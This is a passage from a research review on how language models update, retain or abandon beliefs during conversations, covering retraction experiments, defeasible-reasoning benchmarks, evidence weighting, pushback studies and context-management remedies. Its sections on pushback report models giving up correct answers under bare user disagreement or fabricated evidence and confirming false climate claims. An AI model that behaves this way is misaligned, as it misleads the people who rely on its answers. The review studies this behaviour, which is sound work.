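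However, blocking one position is a fairly weak test, because the model may already have passed the information on to later positions. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (2026) gives evidence of this in a simpler case, where a text says that a meeting is on Thursday and then corrects this to Monday. The paper compares the probabilities of the two days with those in a control text, where Thursday was the day of a dinner. In most models, the original statement still made Thursday more likely relative to Monday. In six of them, this effect remained when only the answer lost access to the original statement, but disappeared when all later positions lost access too. In these six models, the information about Thursday had reached the answer through the words in between, including the correction.

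The pull is a shift in probability, so a model can still answer "Monday" despite it. It also concerns a replaced value, which is easier to handle than one merely withdrawn because the context contains the right answer. Still, it shows that old content can influence a model after an explicit correction, though Park and colleagues did not settle how.

Withdrawn content also appears in wrong answers to longer requests. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* examined problems that ten models had solved originally but failed after the user made or considered a change. When the user rejected a proposal and kept the original request, 60% of the 748 new errors contained the rejected proposal. When the user replaced a requirement, 31% of the 649 new errors contained the old one. The automatic check included explanations and code comments, so some of these models may have mentioned the old content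 without using it. If the difference between the two figures is real, it is evidence that models don't simply prefer whatever came first, since the rejected proposals came after the original request.

### Updates that defeat a conclusion

*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) found much more persistence, though it added contrary evidence and withdrew nothing. Its program generates conversations about invented objects, so a model can't rely on knowledge of real ones. Each conversation begins with some general rules and a question. The program then adds one fact at a time and repeats the question after each.

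The two main types of task are default reasoning and inheritance reasoning. Default reasoning uses chains of rules that hold unless there is an exception. For example, a Zibber is a tool, tools are generally made of titanium, and things made of titanium are generally heavy, so a Zibber should be heavy. A later message might make the Zibber an exception to one of the rules. Other messages contain irrelevant facts or describe a dispute between two experts, one of whom is more reliable. In inheritance reasoning, a property passes from a category to everything below it unless an exception blocks it, and the model has to ignore exceptions that apply only to a different branch.

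For questions whose correct answer changed between the start and the end, Sadhu and colleagues counted how often the model's last answer matched its first and was now wrong. They call this the anchoring rate, although the anchor is the model's own answer rather than an outside number. The last column of the table gives a separate measure, the share of correct answers immediately after a fact that should have overturned a "yes".

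| Model | Kept outdated first answer, default | Kept outdated first answer, inheritance | Correct after contrary fact, default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 48% | 22% | 31% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43% | 5% | 4% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 40% | 64% | 38% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 19% | 7% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 12% | 14% | 87% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12% | 34% | 55% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 5% | 5% | 91% |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 4% | 2% | 96% |
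| Qwen3-32B, thinking | 3% | 0.4% | 87% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 0.3% | 20% |

Reasoning probably accounts for much of the variation. Turning on thinking mode cut Qwen3-32B's rate from 48% to 3%, a convincing comparison because the model and problems were the same. GPT-5-mini, at 2%, is also a reasoning model, while Sadhu and colleagues list GPT-5.1 as a standard one. Task type also matters. GPT-5.1 kept an outdated answer on 43% of the default problems but only 5% of the inheritance problems. Default problems have more complicated updates and, in the hard version, chains of 10 to 20 properties. They aren't harder for every model, though, since Gemma-4-E4B had more trouble with inheritance.

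The measure explains some of the rest. A model counts as having kept its answer only if its final answer matches its first. GPT-5-mini kept its answer 2% of the time, yet it was right after only 20% of the contrary facts, even though it identified 95% of them as weakening the conclusion. Sadhu and colleagues interpret this combination as showing that the model identifies the effect of the evidence but fails to revise its answer.

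A less puzzling explanation may be that GPT-5-mini changed its answers to "unknown". The paper describes a correct revision as a change from "yes" to "no", but models could also reply "unknown". If a Zibber turns out not to be made of titanium, there is one less reason to think it is heavy, but in ordinary logic that doesn't prove it is light. A model that reasoned this way would answer "unknown" and get no credit for it. It would also have a low anchoring rate, because "unknown" is not its first answer. This would fit GPT-5-mini's three results, but accuracy figures can't confirm it without a count of which wrong answers the model gave. The two Llama models did answer "unknown" very often on default problems, so their fairly low rates of keeping an answer aren't good evidence of flexibility.

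The results also depend on the order of the questions, which suggests that these models' ability to revise conclusions isn't robust to a small change in format. Normally the model gave its conclusion first and then said whether the new fact strengthened or weakened it. When the researchers reversed the order for six models, Gemma-4-31B's recognition of weakening facts fell from 97% to 26%. Gemma-4-26B-A4B, which had handled strengthening and weakening facts equally well, became 26 points less accurate on the weakening ones.

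Some of the failures could come from the difficulty of the logic. GPT-5.1 answered 64% of the easy default questions correctly and 55% of the hard ones. A fresh-start comparison would show how many of the errors remain when the model has no earlier answer to keep. Sadhu and colleagues report persistence without that comparison and say they did not investigate its causes.

### The same answer with different evidence behind it

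Both experiments judge a model by its answers, but an answer doesn't show how easily the model would give it up. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, separate the two by asking models to predict coin tosses. Someone who knows nothing about a coin and then sees k heads in n tosses should give the next toss this probability of heads:

P(heads) = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

One head in two tosses gives 2/4, and twenty heads in forty give 21/42, so the prediction is 0.5 in both cases. If sixteen more tosses then produce only four heads, the first prediction should fall to 6/20, or 0.30, but the second only to 25/58, or about 0.43. Li and colleagues define a belief's content as the current prediction and its weight as the number of observations that prediction is worth.

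To measure the weight, they gave models different starting evidence, added the same number of new tosses, m, and fitted a straight line:

new prediction = c + a × (old share of heads) + S × (new share of heads)

weight = m × a / S

If the old evidence counts twice as much as 16 new tosses, its weight is 32. An ideal observer gives 64 tosses a weight of 64, whether they appear as a list of outcomes or as a summary such as "32 heads and 32 tails".

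How far the models revised their predictions depended greatly on whether they had seen the earlier evidence as a list or a summary. Li and colleagues took cases where a list and a summary of 64 tosses had led to almost the same prediction, then added the same 16 tosses to each. In four of six models, the summary-based prediction moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the list-based one. In Qwen3.8-27B, the list-based prediction moved 2.5 times as far. Only Qwen3-32B treated the two alike, and when the researchers reworded the question, it gave the summary five times the weight of the list.

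Across nine open models with 8 to 397 billion parameters, 64 tosses counted as 20 to 53 tosses when presented as a list and as 9 to 151 when presented as a summary. The largest models were no closer to 64 than the smallest. The wording of the question could also change the result for the same model. For Qwen3.5-397B, the same summary counted as 9 tosses when the question asked for the expected number of heads in a hundred tosses, and as 25 when it asked for the chance of heads on the next toss.

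Li and colleagues think that the models estimate their evidence again from the text each time they answer, rather than keeping a running count. The results with written reasoning support this. Three of the open models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total, and 64 tosses then had the weight of 58 to 67, whether they were listed or summarized. When a model miscounted, its answer followed the wrong total. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both the list and the summary a weight near 64, though Claude's reasoning could not be switched off. GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list, so the problem is not confined to small or old models.

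In another test, the researchers changed a model's internal values so that it made the prediction it would have made after a different list of tosses, although no text supported that prediction. In two models with 8 billion parameters, the altered prediction lasted through an irrelevant passage about a library, but sixteen new tosses removed most of it. A prediction based on a real list withstood the same tosses much better. In the firefighter study, by contrast, a belief held up well after its evidence was gone. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the altered prediction lasted about as well as one based on a real list, so this fragility is not true of all language models.

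People also misjudge the weight of evidence. Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky argued in 1992 that people's confidence depends more on how extreme the evidence looks than on how much of it there is. The models' errors are less predictable, since one model can give a summary too little weight and another too much.

Li and colleagues only added evidence, but their result affects the design of retraction experiments. A model can give the same first answer in two conversations but respond differently to a retraction because the evidence came in a different form. Nearly every first answer on the selection task was right, but the ten models may not have held those answers equally firmly. Experimenters comparing models, or a model with a person, should measure how far the same new evidence moves each of them before withdrawing anything.

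### Debriefing conditions that models have not faced

No one seems to have run the full debriefing design on models yet, with two groups seeing opposite invented evidence and a third seeing none. Park and colleagues instead withdrew a premise from a problem with a fixed answer. A model experiment could follow the human one and present the bold firefighter in some conversations, the cautious one in others and neither in the rest.

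Tests should measure how much of a model's belief remains after the evidence is withdrawn, as well as whether any remains. In the first firefighter experiment, about 70% of the gap between the two groups remained after the debriefing. An equivalent figure for a model would show whether it perseveres more or less than people do, which can't be learned from its accuracy on logic problems.

When the evidence in that study was withdrawn, students also learned that others had received the opposite pattern. No model study appears to have used such a debriefing. After a shorter retraction, a model may treat the withdrawal as evidence for the opposite conclusion, but it has little reason to do so if it is told that the opposite evidence was equally available.

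Another missing comparison is between models that explain the evidence before the debriefing and models that don't. In the second firefighter experiment, 84% of the gap survived among students who had written an explanation and 44% among those who had not. With a model, the experimenter could also delete the explanation after the debriefing, which can't be done with a student's memory, and check whether the belief remains. That would separate the influence of the written explanation from that of the original evidence.

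No one seems to have tested models under the other conditions Ross and colleagues used, such as false feedback about the subject's own ability, observers and a longer debriefing. The observer condition would be easy to adapt by having one model read another's conversation. If both models kept the belief to the same extent, a tendency to stick to its own earlier replies could not explain why the first model kept it.

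To test the effect of withdrawing evidence from a model, the debriefing would need to leave out new counterarguments. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), a chatbot persuaded people to believe a conspiracy theory, and a debriefing then lowered their belief by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. But that debriefing also rebutted every specific false claim from the conversation. The result shows that people can recover from a false belief when they get good counterarguments, but it is only weak evidence of what they do when the evidence is simply withdrawn.

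## Why the same models also give way too easily

A model that drops a sound answer after a retraction is reacting to a change in the evidence. But models also drop correct answers only because someone disagrees with them, which seems hard to reconcile with contextual inertia. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) found both inertia and this tendency to give way in the same models, in a single experiment.

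### An answer that the model can or cannot see

The experiment had two stages. In the first, the model answered a question with two options, such as whether the latitude of Ban Pa Sak is 16.8 or 25.3. The researchers measured its confidence using the probabilities it gave the two options, which they rescaled to match how often it was right.

In the second stage, the model got the question again, along with advice supposedly from another model whose stated accuracy ranged from 50% (pure guessing) to 100%. The researchers made up this advice, which agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was blanked out as "xx". They also either left the model's first answer in the context or replaced it with "xx".

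Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, answered 2,000 questions under each of the 36 combinations. Overall, it changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see that answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. When the advice disagreed with its answer, those rates rose to 39.2% and 85.0%. It never changed a visible answer without opposing advice.

Some of this difference is harmless. Judging by the averages, Gemma changed roughly one hidden answer in eight even when the advice was blank, mainly because the researchers let it pick the less likely option some of the time. Showing Gemma its answer removes that randomness, which most users would welcome. But seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gemma had written no reasoning in the first stage, so seeing the letter "b" added nothing it could not work out again from the question.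 Psychologists call this choice-supportive bias, the tendency to favour an option more because one has already chosen it.

Kumaran and colleagues checked whether the model was just copying the answer it was shown. They asked it which of two numbers was even, then replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% when it was shown its own answer, so it was clearly still using the question. The larger Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-preview also changed their answers less often when those answers were visible.

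### How much opposing advice should count

Bayes' rule gives the right response to advice of known accuracy. If p is the model's confidence in its answer and q is the adviser's accuracy, its confidence after the adviser disagrees should be:

new confidence = p(1 − q) / [p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q]

Suppose the model has 80% confidence in its answer and an adviser with 70% accuracy picks the other option. The model's confidence should fall to 0.8 × 0.3 / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38, or about 63%, so it should keep its answer. If the same adviser had agreed, the model's confidence should have risen to 0.56 / 0.62, or about 90%.

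When its first answer was hidden, Gemma reacted to opposing advice 2.58 times as strongly as Bayes' rule prescribes. In the example, a drop of 17 points would become a drop of about 43, from 80% to 37%, and the model would switch answers. The ratio is an average, so the drop on any one question could be quite different. Gemma reacted to supporting advice only about 1.1 times as strongly as it should have.

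The formula also implies that a model should switch only if its confidence is lower than the adviser's accuracy. But when the adviser was only 50% accurate, which made its advice worthless, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above 0.77. That threshold was 0.92 for an adviser with 60% accuracy and 0.96 for one with 70%.

The table shows how far Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was from the Bayesian value. Positive numbers mean too much confidence.

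| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.210 |
| Agrees | 0.051 | 0.090 |
| Disagrees | −0.300 | 0.086 |

When the answer was visible and the advice disagreed, Gemma's confidence was only slightly too high because two errors partly cancelled. Seeing the answer raised its confidence, while opposing advice lowered it too much. After Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost from seeing the answer, opposing advice had twice the effect it should have had. In their regression, seeing the answer adds 0.21 to confidence and opposing advice subtracts 0.48. A model that starts at 0.75 would therefore end up around 0.48, where it is about equally likely to keep or change its answer.

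A model that is always 75% sure of its answer should reject advisers with 50%, 60% or 70% accuracy and follow those with 80%, 90% or 100%, so it should switch half the time. Gemma's confidence varied, so this is only a rough benchmark, but by that standard switching 85% of the time is far too often and 39% is, if anything, not often enough.

The evidence for overweighting is narrower than the evidence for the choice-supportive bias. Kumaran and colleagues couldn't measure overweighting in o1-preview because they had no access to that model's probabilities, and a small DeepSeek model did not follow the advice at all. But they found that a statistical model of Gemma's behaviour, fitted to four-option trivia questions, also predicted Gemma's behaviour on mathematics problems, so the pattern is not limited to questions about latitudes.

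### Pushback and persuasion

The adviser in that experiment came with a stated accuracy, which users who disagree with a chatbot rarely supply. UNESCO and University College London tested this more ordinary situation in *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report presented at the COP31 climate conference in November 2026. According to *AI gets climate science right* (2026), a UN news story carried by Global Issues, the researchers challenged answers that 15 models had got right, and every model gave way. The challenges began with simple disagreement, then added claimed expertise, and finally fabricated evidence.

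About 80% of the answers that changed did so at the first disagreement. This is a share of the changed answers, not of all correct answers. In *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*, Heath (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Heath also writes that every model ended up confirming false statements, such as that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change, while Global Issues reports this of only some models.

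The timing of the fall is more worrying than its size. A model that changes its answer after reading fabricated evidence has been given a reason, although a false one, and even the best models were only 71–77% accurate at judging whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. A user who just says "I don't think that's right" has given no reason, and on settled climate science the remark is hardly evidence. Giving way would sometimes help if the models abandoned wrong answers as readily, but the researchers challenged correct ones, so these results don't show whether they would.

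*Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) used longer arguments. GPT-4o wrote messages arguing for false answers to 1,236 yes-or-no questions, and six models each read up to four such messages in a row. After every message, the researchers asked the question again in a separate prompt and took the answer from the model's probabilities. This kept the model from seeing its answers to earlier checks, and from passing the test by politely rejecting an argument that had in fact shifted its answer.

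The table shows the robustness scores, where 100% means that no answer went from right to wrong within four messages.

| Model | General knowledge | Medicine | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0% | 42.9% | 88.2% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9% | 28.8% | 61.1% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 60.7% | 17.2% | 19.6% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3% | 12.7% | 7.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9% | 4.7% | 45.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% |

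Size was a poor predictor of resistance, since the small Qwen model resisted better on average than the one ten times as large. All the models did worse on medicine than on general knowledge. The researchers selected questions on which GPT-4o was at least 95% confident, which weakens the comparison because the smaller models may have guessed some answers correctly without holding much of a belief to defend. None of the six was a leading model even when the study appeared.

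Asking the models to state their confidence worsened the results in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o-mini's score on hate speech fell from 88.2% to 62.4%. The researchers had expected the request to help, because thinking about one's own certainty can strengthen people's resistance to persuasion. It did raise Mistral 7B's score on general knowledge by 36 points, so the effect depends on the model.

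### Opinions that drift

Many questions in long conversations have no correct answer, which makes a change of mind harder to judge. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two opposing statements, had them debate or read, and then asked again. They counted a shift whenever a model switched statements.

After ten rounds of debate with another model, GPT-5 had shifted on 54.7% of the questions. On a separate 0 to 100 scale measuring how far its opinions moved, they moved an average of 29.2 points away from the side it had started on. The two measures can differ widely, because a 10-point move from 55 to 45 crosses the middle while a 40-point move from 95 to 55 does not.

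| Model | Shifted after debate | Shifted after reading | Shifted after web research |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4% | 12.2% | 10.1% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 24.4% | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| Grok 4 | – | 27.2% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 13.0% | 9.5% |

The debate column is not directly comparable with the other two, because the debates covered moral dilemmas and requests that might be unsafe, while the other columns cover 51 political questions. For the safety debates, Geng and colleagues chose requests on which the two models initially disagreed, so one model had to shift for the pair to agree, and that shift could be toward caution. Geng and colleagues note that Claude often refused such requests and tended to persuade its partner that the requests were harmful.

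A thoughtful person might change their mind about a hard dilemma after ten rounds of arguments, so a shift of this kind is not necessarily a failure. In a version of the debate where one model had to use a particular kind of persuasion, GPT-5 shifted on 72.7% of questions when its partner offered facts and research, and on 64.4% when its partner appealed to the views of respected or high-status people. This is the best sign that the shifts were excessive, because an endorsement can be weak evidence but should not be almost as persuasive as facts.

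In the reading test, the models read political texts of up to 80,000 words each. Grok 4 had the largest shift, at 27.2%. Random variation can't explain the reading results as a whole, because answers moved toward the politics of the text. GPT-5's shift after web research was also just 1.7%, which suggests that its answers to these questions were otherwise quite stable. Research probably had less effect because the research agents kept short excerpts and summaries in their context, while the reading test supplied whole documents.

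Geng and colleagues then masked the sentences most closely related to each political question. On a smaller set of texts and questions, with between 10 and 200 sentences masked, Grok 4 still shifted in 83–90% of cases after conservative texts. They conclude that the general framing of a text matters more than its specific information. But the masked sentences alone also produced shifts in 77–90% of cases, so for Grok 4 and these texts, either part was apparently enough to cause a shift.

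Changes in a model's behaviour may not match changes in its stated opinions. In one task, a model acting as a border official had to approve or deny an applicant with missing documents, and a second model judged which side of the immigration debate the decision reflected. Claude's behaviour changed on 40.0% of the debate questions, while its stated opinions changed on 24.9%. GPT-5's behaviour changed less than its stated opinions did. The behaviour measure may be noisier because it depends on the second model's interpretation of each action.

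### Where the drift levels off

Longer conversations do not always produce more drift. When Geng and colleagues varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds, the stated opinions of GPT-5 and Claude changed early and then settled, but their behaviour kept changing. With texts of 5,000, 20,000 and 80,000 tokens, progressive material had its effect early or not at all, while the effect of conservative material continued to grow.

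In the climate report, most changes came at the first disagreement, which fits the early pattern. Llama 3.2-3B, the smallest model in the persuasion study, also changed early, making 82.5% of its changes after the first message.

A curve can flatten without the model becoming more resistant. Suppose a model would change 40% of its answers after any objection and would never change the other 60%. The share of changed answers would reach 40% after one objection and stay there. Similarly, the progressive texts may have run out of answers to shift, because most of the models' political answers were progressive to begin with.

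Answers can also look stable while the confidence behind them is falling. Huang and colleagues found that models' stated confidence declined with each message before an answer changed. Where answers never changed, confidence stayed high. A researcher who records only yes or no would miss the decline and might conclude that the drift had stopped.

### Whether prominence explains both

Perhaps models are both stubborn and too quick to give way because they put too much weight on whatever stands out in their context. That would be their own reply until someone objects, and then the objection.

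Several results fit this idea. Gemma's confidence rose when its answer was visible and fell too far when it received opposing advice. With both in the context, it switched answers at a rate in between. The idea could also explain why many models abandon well-supported conclusions after a retraction, since the retraction is the latest message and refers to the evidence the model had relied on.

One result that does not fit comes from a version of the latitude test in which Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible first answer came from a different model of similar size. The bias disappeared, even though the answer was just as easy to see. The model changed its mind in 33.2% of cases when the answer was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. This is also strange from a Bayesian point of view, because another model's answer is new information and deserves some weight, while the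 model's own answer is not new, yet the model was swayed only by its own.

That result helps with a problem in the planted-error experiments, where who wrote the error and where it appeared in the conversation changed together. Here, changing the stated author made a large difference. Models may still be swayed by another model's text, since an analyser that only read a conversation also did worse when it could see the assistant's replies. Those replies were full interpretations of what the user wanted, and a single letter without reasoning may be much easier to disregard.

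Prominence alone also can't explain why only opposing advice had too much influence on Gemma. Supporting advice appeared in the same place in the prompt with nearly the same wording, but Gemma gave it about the right weight.

A narrower version of the idea is that text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the parameters. Kumaran and colleagues tested this by inventing cities and listing 400 of them with their latitudes in the prompt, so that the model had all the relevant facts in its context along with its earlier answer. The bias was about as large as before. The model changed its answer in 17.2% of cases when the earlier answer was visible and 33.2% when it was hidden.

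The explanation also risks being true by definition, because whether a model keeps its answer or accepts the objection, one can say afterwards that it chose the more prominent of the two. To make a testable prediction, an experimenter would have to set the prominence in advance, for instance by repeating the objection, moving it earlier or making it longer, while keeping the evidence in it the same.

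Kumaran and colleagues propose two separate mechanisms, a model's drive to stay consistent with its own earlier choice and an oversensitivity to contradiction. They suggest that the oversensitivity may come from training on human ratings, which can reward a model for agreeing with people. This is the usual explanation of sycophancy, the tendency to side with users whether or not they are right. They think sycophancy alone can't explain the behavior, partly because it should also make a model overvalue agreement. That argument is not decisive, since a habit of deferring to others would appear mainly when they disagree. Their better argument is that deference to others cannot explain why a model becomes more confident when it sees its own answer.

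Two mechanisms describe the data better than one, but they don't predict which will dominate in a given conversation. Models may give way on a point that somebody disputes and hold on to whatever nobody questions. In the physical therapy problem, the model accepted the price the user gave but kept its own assumption about insurance, which the user had never mentioned. In the puzzles about Zibbers, models often kept a conclusion after a new fact had undermined it, though nobody told them that the conclusion was wrong. The models gave way when the climate researchers and the fictitious adviser disputed the answer itself.

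The experiments behind this hypothesis differ in too many other ways to settle it. A direct test would use the same set of problems with three kinds of message: a new fact that implicitly undermines the answer, a bare statement that the answer is wrong, and both together. In half the problems, the model's first answer should be right, and a harmless new fact should replace the undermining one. If the hypothesis is correct, the model will abandon many right answers when it is simply told they are wrong, and will keep many wrong answers when it is given only the undermining fact.

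## Methods that help models revise, and what they cost

A method that makes a model repair more of its wrong answers may also make it drop more right ones, so a higher repair rate does not by itself mean better judgement. The model in the earlier example got 70% of its first answers right, kept 99% of these, repaired 10% of the wrong ones and finished at about 72%. A prompt that tripled the repair rate to 30% but lowered the share of right answers kept to 90% would also leave it at 72% (0.7 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.30). Testing this prompt only on wrong first answers would show the higher repair rate but miss the lost right answers. The benchmark on which the word "Wait" worked so well contained only wrong answers, and tests of several other methods also left out right ones.

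### Repeating the requirements

The simplest remedy is to restate what the user has said, leaving the model's replies in place. Laban and colleagues tried this in two ways on the four sharded tasks with right-or-wrong answers. In one version, every user message repeated all the earlier requirements and added a new one. In the other, the conversation ran as usual and a final message listed all the requirements.

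| Model | Sharded | Repeated every turn | One final recap | All pieces in one message | Full task at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 | 84.4 | 86.8 |
| GPT-4o | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 | 90.9 | 93.0 |

For GPT-4o, repetition recovered 18% of the gap between sharded and full prompts, and the final recap recovered 52%. The recap is hard to use in practice because nobody knows in advance which message will be the last. Software could add a recap to every message instead, but that is the repetition condition, which works less well and makes each user message longer than the last.

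The recap also gave the model another attempt, an advantage that has little to do with restating information. Sharded conversations ended as soon as the model answered correctly, so the recap came only after failures. GPT-4o then answered correctly in about 43% of those cases. The experiment can't show how the same message would affect a correct answer.

When a conversation goes wrong, Laban and colleagues advise users to ask the model to list everything they have told it, then paste the list into a new conversation. This takes little effort, but the model may mix its own assumptions into the list. In *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations*, 53.3% of database queries were correct when a model faithfully condensed the conversation at each turn, compared with 56.1% when the conversation was left untouched. When it was not told to look for errors, the condensing model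 did not point out any mistakes by the assistant in its 340 summaries. Users should therefore check that the list contains only what they said.

### Clearing and rebuilding the history

Wan and colleagues tested periodically clearing an agent's history. Each time the history reaches twelve rounds of action and result, the software deletes all but the latest round. They compared this with keeping the full history and with a sliding window of the six latest rounds. Over eight tasks, including mazes, strategy games and a shopping website, Qwen3-8B averaged 54.4 with the full history, 64.9 with the window and 68.9 with clearing.

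Adding a summary of the deleted rounds gave 68.8, so the benefit came from the deletion. Clearing also takes less computation than the window. Between clearings, text is only added at the end, so the system can reuse its earlier calculations. The window drops its oldest round at every step, which forces the system to recalculate.

The effect of clearing varied widely between tasks. Qwen3-8B's maze score rose from 39 to 83. GPT-4o-mini's overall score rose from 64.6 to 71.1, but its score fell from 62.0 to 54.5 in a simulated household and from 45.5 to 39.8 on the shopping website. An agent searching a house needs a record of which cupboards it has already opened, and clearing may delete that record.

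Clearing an agent's history deletes good plans and bad ones alike, so it helps when that history does more harm than good on average. The test was fair in this respect because the agents played whole tasks, and their scores include any losses from forgetting something useful.

Huang and colleagues, who had varied the history of real conversations, trained a classifier to decide for each user message whether the model needs its earlier replies. The classifier estimates the probability that a judge would prefer the reply written with the full history. The software then subtracts a penalty for length:

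score = P(full history gives the better reply) − λ × relative length of the earlier replies

The method keeps the replies if the score reaches a threshold. The constant λ represents how much the operator cares about cost. With GPT-5.2, the method kept over 99% of the performance of always using the full history while using 87% of the tokens. It saves a modest number of tokens and doesn't improve quality, so it should not count as a cure for context pollution. It has an advantage over deleting every reply because it can keep them when the user refers back to one, for example by writing that "the second one" is not working.

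*Agentic Context Management* uses an analyser that first writes a description of the task from the user's messages alone. The analyser then compares the assistant's work with that description. If it finds a problem, the software replaces the conversation with the description and a list of the work that the analyser judged correct. This resembles the rewriting experiment by Liu and colleagues, which recovered more than half of the sharded loss. On 107 database problems not selected for difficulty, accuracy rose from 56.1% with the full conversation to 75.7%, compared with 69.2% when the software only deleted the assistant's replies. On 100 programming problems, it rose from 83% to 92%. The mathematics results are less informative, because 47% of the analyser's notes already contained the answer and there was no gain on the other problems.

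The analyser detects that a conversation contains errors but does not separate good replies from bad ones. In one test, the researchers planted a false statement and a true one among the assistant's replies. Rebuilding removed the false statement in 97.6% of 126 conversations, but it also removed most of the true statements. In other conversations, with nothing planted, it kept only 5 of 66 passages and none of those that had been helping the model. The gain therefore comes from starting again with a clean description of the task.

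That works only if the user's messages contain everything the model needs. In the customer-service tasks, models without their earlier replies scored 0%. Three models scored between 57.9% and 71.9% with a cautious version of the rebuilding method, and between 68.4% and 78.9% with their full history. Rebuilding never scored higher than keeping the full history, though the difference was not statistically significant for any of the three.

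### Reviews in a new session and editable transcripts

A user can also leave the conversation as it is and have a new session review what it produced. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) planted five errors in each of 30 outputs from Claude Opus 4.6, a mix of code, technical documents and presentation scripts. The same model then reviewed the outputs in four ways. Precision is the share of reported problems that matched a planted error, recall is the share of planted errors found, and F1 combines the two.

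| Review | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, finished text only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| New session, text and original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Same session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Same session, second review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The new session did better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), though the language of the reviews also differed between those two conditions. It did not do significantly better than a single review in the same session (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper claimed that it did, but Song later excluded one run because its records could not be confirmed as unedited model output. The advantage is significant only with that run included (p = 0.043), so the evidence for the popular advice to review in a fresh chat is weaker than it first looked.

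All 30 texts contained errors, so the experiment doesn't show whether a new session would report problems in a text that had none. It might, because about two thirds of the problems it reported matched no planted error, although some of these may have been real faults in the original text. A user who accepted every suggestion would make many unnecessary changes. The new session also lacks the writer's reasons for particular choices, but giving it the original request did not help.

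In *Mutable Transcripts*, Barry and Hines (2026) present a prototype that lets users edit the conversation. A user who has asked about a country's GDP in 2021 can switch to an editing mode and write that the year should have been 2022. A model then rewrites the whole transcript, including its own replies, and the new version replaces the old one. The user can also remove a digression or apply a new constraint to everything said so far.

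Seventeen people, most of them technology professionals, corrected three conversations with and without the editing mode. They found the edited transcripts cleaner and clearer, felt more confident that the chatbot would follow the corrections, and were less inclined to start over. In example conversations from the three tasks, editing cut the average length from 8 turns to 4. In the unedited versions, 71% of the tokens belonged to content the user had since replaced or dropped.

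But these ratings are of the interface, and Barry and Hines did not measure whether the model's later answers were more accurate. The method relies on the user to decide what was wrong. If the user is mistaken, the edit overwrites a right answer and removes the text that might have revealed the mistake. Rewriting everything also takes longer as the conversation grows. Barry and Hines also mention that an attacker could disguise or rewrite earlier messages, and that it becomes harder to establish afterwards why the model answered as it did.

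### Finding the turn that went wrong

The common weakness of these history methods is that they delete too much. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, October 2026) presents a method called Loci that tries to find the particular misunderstanding and remove only that. Loci treats a conversation as a series of constraints on what the user wants. Suppose a user wants a non-stop flight "not before 6 p.m." The assistant correctly records that the flight should be non-stop, but records the time as "before 6 p.m." It then offers the only flight that fits both recorded constraints, and the user rejects it.

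Loci now considers every other flight the user might want. For each flight, it multiplies one factor per recorded constraint. The factor is ρ, the assumed reliability of the assistant's records, if the constraint allows the flight, and (1 − ρ) × q if it rules the flight out, where q reflects how likely that particular mistake would be. The products, rescaled to add up to 1, are the probabilities of the flights (assuming that all were equally likely at the start). The suspicion attached to a constraint is the total probability of the flights it rules out:

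suspicion of constraint i = sum of P(flight) over all flights that constraint i excludes

Say there are four other flights: two non-stop evening flights, a daytime flight with a stop and an evening flight with a stop. With ρ = 0.9 and q = 1, the first three each get 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, because each violates one constraint. The last violates both and gets 0.01. The time constraint excludes three flights with a total weight of 0.19 out of 0.28, so its score is 0.68. The non-stop constraint scores 0.10 / 0.28, or 0.36. The scores can add up to more than 1 because both constraints may be wrong.

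If the highest score is low, the assistant keeps its records and carries on. If it is in the middle, the assistant asks the user to confirm the constraint, and if it is high, the assistant drops the constraint without asking. It then repeats the process for the remaining constraints.

Morosini and colleagues tested Loci on a guessing game in which Llama-3.1-8B asked yes-or-no questions about a hidden animal, food, object or place. After a wrong guess, Loci needed an average of 8.1 further interactions to get the right answer, compared with 41.8 for starting again and 20.2 for checking the most recent constraints first. Across the four categories, Loci needed 46–79% fewer interactions than the best alternative. It also beat Llama's own attempts to identify where it had gone wrong, by 41% when both methods checked every suspected error with the user.

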